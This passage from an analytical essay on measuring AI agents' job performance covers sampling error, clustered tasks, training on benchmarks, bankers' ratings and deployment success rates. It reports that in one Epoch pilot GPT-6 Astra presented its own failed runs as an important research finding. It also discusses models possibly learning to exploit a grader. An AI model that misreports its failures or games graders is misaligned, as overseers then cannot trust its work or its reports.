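Lau and colleagues ran each model three times, and its overall score had a standard deviation of 1 to 2 points across runs. This is close to the standard error of 2 calculated above, but it measures something different, because every run used the same 100 tasks. If those tasks happen to be easier than a junior banker's usual work, the scores can agree closely across runs and still all be too high.

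*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (US National Institute of Standards and Technology, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, which is the measure required to support a claim about a job.

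Suppose the spread between runs is 1.5 points and the sampling error from the choice of tasks is 2. The standard error of an average over $R$ runs is then

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{2^2 + \frac{1.5^2}{R}}$$

This is 2.5 points for one run, 2.2 for three and 2.0 for a hundred. After the first few runs, a designer who wants more precision should add more tasks rather than more runs.

Repeated runs do show an employer whether an agent will succeed every time it gets the same request. In APEX-Agents, GPT-5.2 passed 23 percent of tasks on an average attempt. It passed 40 percent at least once in eight attempts, but only 11 percent all eight times. A bank can give people the kinds of task an agent always fails, but if the failures are unpredictable, it has to check all of the agent's work.

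### Tasks that share a setting

The 480 tasks in APEX-Agents come from only 33 simulated projects. For each project, experts played roles such as partner, analyst and client for five to ten days, leaving an average of 166 files. Experts then wrote 8 to 20 tasks using those files. An agent that misunderstands how one project's accounts are organised may fail several of that project's tasks for the same reason. Another task from the same project therefore adds less information than a task from a new one, and the margin of error is wider than it would be for 480 independent tasks.

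The usual correction depends on $\rho$, the correlation between results on two tasks from the same project. With $n$ tasks in groups of average size $m$, the number of independent tasks that would give the same precision is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + \rho(m-1)}$$

Gemini 3 Flash scored 24.0 percent, and Vidgen and colleagues give a margin of 3.3 points, which they calculated by resampling individual tasks as if they were independent. With an average of 14.5 tasks per project, the correction changes this as follows:

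| Assumed correlation within a project | Equivalent independent tasks | Margin for Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 480 | 3.3 points |
| 0.02 | 378 | 3.7 points |
| 0.1 | 204 | 5.1 points |
| 0.3 | 95 | 7.4 points |

Nobody outside Mercor can tell from the published averages which row is right. At 0.1, the plausible range for Gemini 3 Flash widens from about 21–27 percent to 19–29 percent.

Some comparisons would also become less certain. Vidgen and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 was significantly better than Claude Opus 4.5, with a p-value of 0.007. If the differences between the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.1 within projects, the p-value rises to about 0.08, no longer significant by the usual standard. The correlation may well be lower for differences than for scores, since a difficult project is difficult for both models.

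*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors for such data. These estimate the correlation from the results instead of assuming it. Resampling whole projects is a simple alternative. Both methods need a reasonable number of projects, and *GYROval* (2026), a paper on cultural values in language models, cites a common minimum of about 50. Below that, clustered standard errors tend to be too small. APEX-Agents has 33 projects, only 10 of them in investment banking. Its designers could gain more precision from 20 new projects with five tasks each than from 100 new tasks in the existing projects.

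Shared projects also have an advantage, because an agent has to find the right file among 166, as an employee would. Building a separate project for every task would cost far more. The design is defensible, but the margin of error should account for the tasks that share a project.

### Work that the sample can't reach

Testing more tasks reduces sampling error only for the kinds of work on the list. The armed services removed some tasks before selecting any, and all except the Marine Corps dropped tasks that involved live fire. One test for a grenade launcher covered everything except whether the soldier could fire a grenade accurately. The National Research Council committee thought such omissions threatened the whole idea of representativeness, even where safety or cost made them necessary.

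Other omissions do little harm. A mechanic may have to wire down screws 20 or 30 times in one job on an aircraft engine, but a test needs to include this only once. It seems safe to leave out work when the test already includes a task that requires the same skill. By this standard, a banking benchmark can leave out the tenth update of a share-price table but not meetings and coordination, which take up more than a quarter of analysts' time in the APEX survey.

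In APEX-Agents, the project files include emails and chat messages between the experts, so an agent has to understand how other people coordinate but doesn't have to coordinate with anyone itself. Each task is a single request, and the agent is told that it can't ask for help or clarification. Lau and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in BankerToolBench, which leaves out teamwork and guidance that changes during a task. An agent wouldn't score lower on either benchmark for failing to ask about an ambiguous request.

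BankerToolBench is also limited to task materials built from public information, and its market data tool covers about 690 US public companies. A thousand more tasks of this kind would provide little evidence about performance in selling a family-owned German manufacturer that has never published detailed accounts. The designer has to exclude such work from the claim about job performance or sample it separately.

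### Training on the test

The sampling argument also assumes that nobody prepared the agent for these particular tasks. Lau and colleagues tested how much training on the benchmark could raise a score. They put 80 tasks in a training set, held out the other 20, and trained two small open models, Qwen 3 4B and Qwen 3 32B, with the rubric score as the only reward. They tried two training methods:

| Model | Held-out score before training | After the first method | After the second method |
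|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B | 1% | 13% | 11% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 3% | 12% | 14% |

The gains are probably too large to come from a lucky choice of 20 tasks, although Lau and colleagues tried only one split. The differences between the trained models are small enough to ignore.

The models hadn't trained on the held-out tasks, so they can't have gained by memorising the answers. But those tasks have the same tools, output folder and grader as the training tasks. The rubrics are also similar, because Lau and colleagues gave the bankers pre-written items for each type of task, with only a key value to fill in, to make grading more consistent. An AI model could therefore learn what this benchmark rewards in a financial model of a debt-funded takeover without becoming much better at analysing takeovers.

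It may have learned something even simpler. The untrained models often failed to produce a usable file, and more than half of their attempts scored zero. Learning to save a spreadsheet in the right folder would raise the score without any knowledge of banking. The grader's mistakes could then add points, since at its measured rate of wrong passes, a file that should fail every rubric item would still score about 19. Unless the grader makes fewer of these mistakes on very bad files, they could account for a good part of a score of 13. Lau and colleagues saw no sign that the models had learned to exploit the grader, but say they can't rule it out.

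The trained models used their tools more often, and an agent that looks up a company's accounts is more useful than one that doesn't. But this skill is general, and most of the improvement was probably in operating the test environment. The experiment can't show how much was in banking skill.

Better experiments could separate the two. Reynolds suggests holding out whole templates or families of questions, so Lau and colleagues could leave all merger-model tasks out of training and then test the AI model on them. They could also train a model on office tasks from another field in the same environment. If its banking score rose just as much, the gain would have little to do with banking.

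The strongest models can already save a file, so we can learn little about them from this experiment. But Lau and colleagues note that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 are the first leading models with public evidence of optimisation for investment banking. This is as legitimate as a bank training its analysts. It becomes a problem for the benchmark if the training tasks resemble the benchmark more than the benchmark resembles the job, because scores will then rise faster than competence.

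### What private tasks can reveal

Lau and colleagues ask developers not to train on BankerToolBench. They put a canary in the data, a unique string that developers can search for to find the benchmark and remove it from their training material. This works only if developers look for it. Lau and colleagues also made additional tasks by the same process and kept them private. If a model does much better on the public tasks than on the private ones, its developers may have trained it on the public ones.

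A small gap between public and private scores is weak evidence that a model trained on the public tasks. With 100 tasks in each set and a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of the gap is 2.8 points, so even a 5-point gap could be chance. The private tasks may also be harder. Models released before the benchmark can help estimate that difference, because they can't have trained on its tasks. If they score 1 point lower on the private tasks and a new model scores 9 points lower, difficulty explains only about 1 of those 9 points.

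However, testing a model on private tasks made by the same process can't show whether it has adapted to the format, because a model that has learned what these rubrics usually reward will do equally well on both sets. To find out whether its skill extends further, someone has to test it on tasks that other people wrote and graded differently.

NIST started a program in July 2026 that tests models on data their developers can't see. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, researchers and domain experts can contribute datasets and receive comparative results for leading models. Designers of a job benchmark could use such a program to keep their private tasks out of training data, but they would still have to make the tasks representative of the job.

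### Releasing results task by task

Several calculations above use assumed numbers, such as a standard deviation of 20 points or a correlation of 0.1 within projects. Anyone with each agent's score on each task could replace these with estimates from the data in minutes, and could also compare two agents task by task.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that published scores should come with item-level data whenever law and ethics allow. It introduces OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses to over 160,000 benchmark questions, and uses it to look for faults that averages hide. In one set of 1,000 simple deduction questions about which animal another animal fears, the questions formed three clusters according to how models performed on them. The clusters largely matched the correct answer: sheep in one, wolf in another, and mouse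 or cat in the third. This suggests that the scores partly reflected which animals a model tended to name, not only its ability to deduce.

An average score can also stay nearly the same while results on individual tasks change a lot. Reynolds describes data from an experiment that added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. Across 32 combinations of model and benchmark, the median change in the overall score was under 1 percentage point, but the median of the average change per question was almost 7. An employer who cares about one kind of task could see a large drop that the overall score doesn't show.

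Outsiders often can't do such analyses at present. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many benchmarks on a common scale, had to use average scores because many benchmarks had no results for individual questions.

The main objection to releasing item-level data is that publishing questions and answers makes it easier to train on them. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that designers can hold some questions back, delay publication or give access only to verified researchers. The extra work is mostly converting and checking responses that evaluators already have.

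The conflict is limited for a job benchmark, because most of the calculations in this section don't require the tasks themselves. A designer can keep the tasks private and publish a table that gives each task's code, workflow and project, along with the agent, run and score. Readers could use it to calculate margins of error, clustering and their own weighted totals. They couldn't detect a fault like the one in the animal questions, which researchers found by comparing the scores with the answers, so independent auditors would still need access to the tasks and rubrics.

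## Checking scores against performance at work

Adding tasks to a benchmark makes its score a better estimate of how an agent would do on other tasks of the same kinds. To find out whether the agent would also do well in the job, evaluators have to compare its scores with a criterion, a separate measure of job performance.

Criterion evidence varies in strength. In the weakest kind, experts rate the outputs the benchmark scored. Their ratings can show that the rubrics reward the wrong things, but the tasks and conditions still come from the benchmark. An employer gets stronger evidence by trying an agent on tasks from its own business, because the tasks and standards come from a real workplace. Results from deployment are potentially the strongest evidence, because people use the work and mistakes have consequences. However, these results are hard to interpret because people choose which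 tasks to give the agent.

### How well work samples predict people's performance

For years, psychologists cited a correlation of 0.54 between work sample scores and job performance. Roth, Bobko and McFarland (2005), in *A Meta-Analysis of Work Sample Test Validity*, found problems in the older research and calculated an average of 0.26, or 0.33 after correcting for errors in the measures of job performance. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, also give 0.33 for work samples, compared with 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.31 for tests of general cognitive ability.

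If scores and performance both follow bell curves and have a correlation of $r$, the higher scorer of two random applicants will also be the better worker with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

With a correlation of 0.33, the higher scorer of two people does better at the job 61 percent of the time, so even a work sample, a test made of pieces of the job, is a modest guide to which of them will do better. One reason is that supervisors also value things a work sample doesn't measure, such as turning up on time and helping colleagues.

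A benchmark designer can't borrow the 0.33. It describes how differences between people's scores relate to differences in their work, and it would be the same whether all of them were competent or none were. Differences between AI models also have another source, which is that newer models are better at nearly everything. If a designer compares models from several years, this alone can produce a high correlation, but a bank chooses between the current leaders. If their scores vary only $u$ times as much as the scores of all models, and the scatter around the trend is the same, the correlation among them is

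$$r' = \frac{ur}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2r^2}}$$

Suppose benchmark scores and job performance have a correlation of 0.9 across three years of models, and the standard deviation of scores is a quarter as large among the leading models. The correlation among the leading models is then only 0.46, and the higher scorer of two leading models will do the job better 65 percent of the time. Any estimate of the correlation among the leading models will also be very imprecise because there are so few of them.

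### Bankers' ratings of BankerToolBench outputs

Lau and colleagues asked 21 investment bankers to review files that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 had produced for BankerToolBench, and collected 172 ratings. The bankers rated how close each output was to something they would send to a vice president or managing director, from 1 (unusable) to 5 (sendable as it stands). They also said whether they would start from scratch and how likely a bad outcome would be if they submitted the work unchanged.

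No output received a 5. The true rate could still be as high as 1.7 percent (3/172) if the ratings were independent, and somewhat higher here because each banker gave about eight ratings.

Lau and colleagues then chose a less strict standard and called an output acceptable if a banker gave it a 4 or a 5. In practice this meant a 4, "needs light edits". They looked for the benchmark score $T$ that best separated acceptable outputs from the rest, as measured by the relative risk:

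$$\text{Relative risk} = \frac{P(\text{acceptable} \mid \text{score} \geq T)}{P(\text{acceptable} \mid \text{score} < T)}$$

The best cutoff was 80, with a relative risk of 3.35. For comparison, a second banker was 3.68 times as likely to find an output acceptable if the first had. Lau and colleagues conclude that the cutoff predicts a banker's opinion nearly as well as another banker does, and can "accurately transform" scores into a pass rate. GPT-5.4 passed 16 percent of tasks at launch, and nearly half of the nine models passed no more than 4 percent.

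"Accurately" is too strong, because a relative risk doesn't show what proportion of passing outputs are acceptable. Here is an invented breakdown of the 172 ratings with nearly the same relative risk:

| Benchmark score | Acceptable | Not acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| 80 or more | 9 | 19 |
| Below 80 | 14 | 130 |

Bankers accept 32 percent of the outputs that score above the cutoff and 10 percent of those below it, a ratio of 3.3. With these numbers, the 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio would run from about 1.6 to 6.9. But two thirds of the outputs that pass are unacceptable, and most of the outputs that bankers accept score below the cutoff. The pass rate (16 percent) is close to the acceptance rate (13 percent) only because these two kinds of error nearly cancel out.

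The interval doesn't account for how Lau and colleagues chose the cutoff. They picked 80 because it gave the best result on these same ratings, so part of the 3.35 is probably luck. The figure for agreement between bankers wasn't selected in this way. It would be fairer to choose the cutoff using half of the tasks and calculate the relative risk on the other half.

Agreement with a second banker is also a low standard, because when one banker gave one of the better ratings, another agreed well under half the time. The cutoff is partly excusable, since no score could predict such inconsistent ratings well. Averaging five bankers' ratings of each output would make the criterion more reliable, and it would then be easier to tell whether a poor match came from the scores or the ratings.

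GPT-5.4 passed mostly the same tasks each time. It passed 13 percent of tasks in all three runs, whereas a model with an independent 16 percent chance of passing on every attempt would do so on only 0.4 percent. This consistency would help a bank decide what to delegate if a pass were a reliable sign of acceptable work.

### Blind comparisons

In a second study, bankers saw two outputs for the same task without knowing which models had produced them, and chose the one they preferred. The last three columns show how often they preferred GPT-5.4, the model with the higher benchmark score, leaving out ties:

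| GPT-5.4 compared with | Score gap | Formatting | Accuracy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (48 comparisons) | 27 points | 100% | 97.7% | 97.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (30 comparisons) | 5 points | 51.7% | 82.6% | 75.9% |

The 75.9 percent corresponds to 22 of 29 decisions, so the true figure could be from about 58 to 88 percent. Bankers probably prefer GPT-5.4's work to Claude's, but the size of the preference is uncertain. The even split on formatting isn't evidence against the rubrics, which give the most weight to technical correctness and rank Claude first on client readiness.

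When Lau and colleagues later asked the bankers about checks they might have forgotten, many admitted missing important ones, such as whether the key values in a spreadsheet were formulas. This is a fair argument for detailed rubrics, because if those values are typed in, a managing director who changes the purchase price will soon notice that the other figures don't change. But a designer who questions the judges after seeing their answers can explain away almost any disagreement with the scores. It would be better to give reviewers enough time and a short checklist beforehand, and then accept their verdict.

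These two studies support the scoring inference in Kane's chain. The scores reflect, at least roughly, what bankers value in these files, and bankers can see the difference between two models whose scores are far apart. The studies provide no evidence for extrapolation, because the bankers rated outputs from the benchmark's own tasks and nobody used the work in a deal.

### Why another benchmark is not a criterion

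Comparing a new benchmark with an established one costs much less than recruiting 21 bankers. When psychologists compare tests, they check that a test agrees closely with others that measure the same thing (convergent validity) and less closely with tests of different things (discriminant validity).

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied both ideas to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. They excluded four benchmarks that barely separated the models and four with formatting problems. Among the other 48, reasoning benchmarks ranked models in much the same order, but they agreed about as well with knowledge benchmarks as with each other. A high correlation between two reasoning benchmarks is therefore poor evidence that either one measures reasoning in particular.

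The answers to individual questions showed the same pattern. Desai and colleagues predicted each model's answers in two ways, using either a single ability for both benchmarks in a pair or a separate ability for each. For pairs of one reasoning and one knowledge benchmark, using separate abilities improved the predictions by only 0.011 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Some benchmarks seem to measure something other than what their names suggest. Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, agreed more with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias tests. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

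Desai and colleagues tested whether two benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension or refusal agreed more if they had the same subject or the same kind of grader. Agreement was more strongly predicted by both benchmarks using a language model as the grader (coefficient 0.526) than by a shared subject (−0.058). If BankerToolBench and APEX-Agents rank models alike, it may be partly because they share a Gemini grader.

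The study covers only automatically scored benchmarks in which a model answers a single prompt, so its findings may not apply to agents that work for hours on a spreadsheet. It also doesn't remove the effect of general ability, which could account for much of the overlap between reasoning and knowledge.

A designer could test a job benchmark by running the same models on banking and accounting tasks, then having both an automated grader and professionals in each field score the models' work. The automated banking scores should agree more with the bankers' ratings than with the automated accounting scores. If they don't, the automated banking scores probably reflect general ability or the grader's biases more than skill in banking.

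### Workers' ratings of thousands of tasks

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) at MIT collected expert ratings on a far larger scale for *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They took tasks from O\*NET and kept those on which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10 percent of the time. This produced 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks, and five of 41 models attempted each example. Workers with relevant experience then gave more than 60,000 ratings of how a hypothetical manager would see the output. They rated 60 percent of outputs as good enough to use without edits, 49.7 percent as at least as good as an average worker's, and 27 percent as better than that. The share usable without edits ranged from 49.8 percent in law to 69 percent for the text-based parts of installation, maintenance and repair.

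These workers would have used most of the outputs unchanged, while the bankers wouldn't have sent any of those they reviewed. Task length explains little of the difference. Mertens and colleagues found that acceptance falls by about 6.6 percentage points when a task takes ten times as long, so going from 1.5 hours to BankerToolBench's average of 5 would lower it by about 3 points. The bankers also reviewed outputs from newer models.

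Two other explanations are more plausible. The MIT survey's tasks required text, whereas most of BankerToolBench's require a spreadsheet, often with other files that have to match it. A hypothetical manager is also probably easier to satisfy than the managing director a banker actually reports to.

The 61.1 percent that Lyu and Thompson report probably comes from the same survey as the MIT study's 60 percent, so it doesn't independently confirm that figure. Lyu and Thompson also co-wrote the MIT study, and both sets of ratings use the same nine-point scale.

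The survey is useful as a criterion mainly because of its breadth. A benchmark designer could compare each model's benchmark score with the share of its outputs that workers in the same field accepted. With 41 models, a correlation of 0.5 would have a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.23 to 0.70, which is still imprecise but much narrower than the interval with nine models. However, nobody in the survey had to face the consequences of using the output, and a worker who reads a plausible report may not notice that a figure is wrong.

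The data also end in the third quarter of 2025. By then, frontier models had an acceptance rate above 70 percent on tasks of about 1.5 hours, up from 60 percent in the second quarter of 2024. Mertens and colleagues project a rate of 88 to 97 percent by 2030 if progress continues at the same pace.

### An employer's own tasks

Epoch AI has tested models on the work of its own staff, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), Epoch gave six models 11 tasks in October 2026. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements Epoch would apply to an employee.

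Hong and colleagues warn against reading this as 65 percent of the way to automation, since Epoch would have rejected or revised all of these outputs if a person had submitted them. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited answer length so tightly that 22 percent of runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A person who made that mistake might well have met most of the other requirements, but the experiment would still have been useless.

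Hong and colleagues removed a basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. An employer's decision to rely on a model's output is better evidence of success than any rating. However, removing the task lowers the average score. If Epoch had kept it alongside the other 11 and scored it 100, an average of 65 would have become 68.

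As on the work tasks, the two leaders were close on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent on Epoch's tasks, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two models roughly tie on the index. None of the six models tested in this round met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

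If the November test had about 11 tasks, and the difference between the two models had a standard deviation of 20 points across tasks, the standard error of the average gap would be 20/√11, or about 6 points. A gap of 17 points would then be unlikely to arise by chance.

An index can hide such a difference because two models can reach the same total with different component scores. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 overall and set a record in mathematics, but trailed it on software engineering, 164 to 167. Two models that tie on the index can therefore perform clearly differently for an employer that needs mostly one kind of work.

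*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks the two newer models in the opposite order. It places GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 professional tasks, despite the model's weak results in software engineering. Both rankings can be right, because GDPx covers fields such as chip design and quantitative trading, while Epoch's tasks cover the work of a small research organisation. A bank has no good reason to prefer either test to one on its own past deals.

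Employers can also license their work to a benchmark designer. Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026) uses ten programming tasks from private company codebases, including billing and tax calculations. Fable 5.1 scored highest, solving the task in 38.8 percent of attempts, or 31 of 80 if each task was attempted eight times, as the published totals imply. Ten tasks is a very small sample, however many times each is repeated, and all of them come from companies that were willing to license their code. The result is close to a trial at work for one of those companies, but for anyone else it is an unusually realistic benchmark.

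### Results in deployment

OpenAI has published some of the most detailed figures on agents in everyday use. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report from November 18, measures how its own researchers use coding agents. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), these are the estimated shares of tasks that agents completed without human help:

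| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. Because the researchers wanted the results and no benchmark designer chose the tasks, these figures are closer to job performance than any BankerToolBench score.

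Success rates at work reflect only the tasks that researchers choose to delegate. Suppose an agent succeeds at 80 percent of easy tasks and 20 percent of hard ones. If researchers delegate equal numbers of each, its success rate is 50 percent. If they then learn what it is good at and delegate four easy tasks for every hard one, the rate rises to 68 percent, even though the agent hasn't changed. The rate can also fall if researchers become more ambitious and delegate a larger share of hard tasks.

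OpenAI wrote in September that its agents were handling increasingly complex tasks, so the rise from 23 to 46 percent may understate the improvement. But the company has an interest in reporting progress, and both the success rates and the human times are estimates. Completing a task without help also doesn't necessarily mean completing it correctly.

A claim that an AI system "can" do a task may mean that it sometimes does the task or that it does so reliably. In the same September post, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, its agents were completing about a third of the four-to-eight-hour tasks on their own. Both statements can be true if "can" means "sometimes does", but an employer who took it to mean "reliably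 does" would expect far too much of the agents.

Deployment also reveals costs that benchmarks tend to leave out. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some OpenAI researchers use up to \$23,000 worth of coding agents a day. Agents this expensive could pass every benchmark task and still be a poor replacement for a junior employee.

A bank could avoid the selection problem by randomly assigning half of incoming requests to a junior banker and half to an agent. The same senior bankers would review both without knowing who did the work. The bank would record how long each file took to correct and whether anyone later found an error in it. It would need about 200 requests in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between acceptance rates of 80 and 90 percent. A large bank could probably collect these in a few weeks. It would want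 to exclude requests where an unnoticed error could ruin a deal, so the result would not apply to those requests.

### Scores since launch

The first published scores on the three main job benchmarks are now history:

| Benchmark | Best model at launch | Score | What the score counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval (2025) | Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% | Outputs that experts judged at least as good as a professional's |
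| APEX-Agents (January 2026) | Gemini 3 Flash | 24.0% | Tasks passed on an average attempt |
| BankerToolBench (April 2026) | GPT-5.4 | 16% | Outputs that scored at least 80 |

The three percentages measure different things, so they don't show that banking is three times as hard for AI as the work in GDPval. GDPval's score is itself a form of expert rating that compares the AI's work with a professional's, whereas the other two scores depend on automated graders.

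Progress since then has been fast. Mercor's best listed score on the investment banking part of APEX-Agents is 77.1 percent, compared with a launch score of 24.0 percent across all three professions. OpenAI has released at least three models since GPT-5.4, including GPT-6.2 Astra. The finding that bankers would send none of the outputs as they stood therefore applies to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and is weak evidence about the models a bank could buy in December 2026.

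The link between scores and acceptability may also have changed. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 58 and 53 on BankerToolBench, so not many of the files the bankers rated can have scored far above 80. If a newer agent averages 85, most of its work will be in the range where the ratings provide the least evidence. Its developers may have trained it on similar rubrics, which could raise its scores faster than the quality of its work, or its remaining mistakes may be harder to spot. Before applying the old cutoff to such an agent, Lau and colleagues would need bankers to rate a sample of its files, then check whether the bankers accept them as often as older models' files with the same scores.
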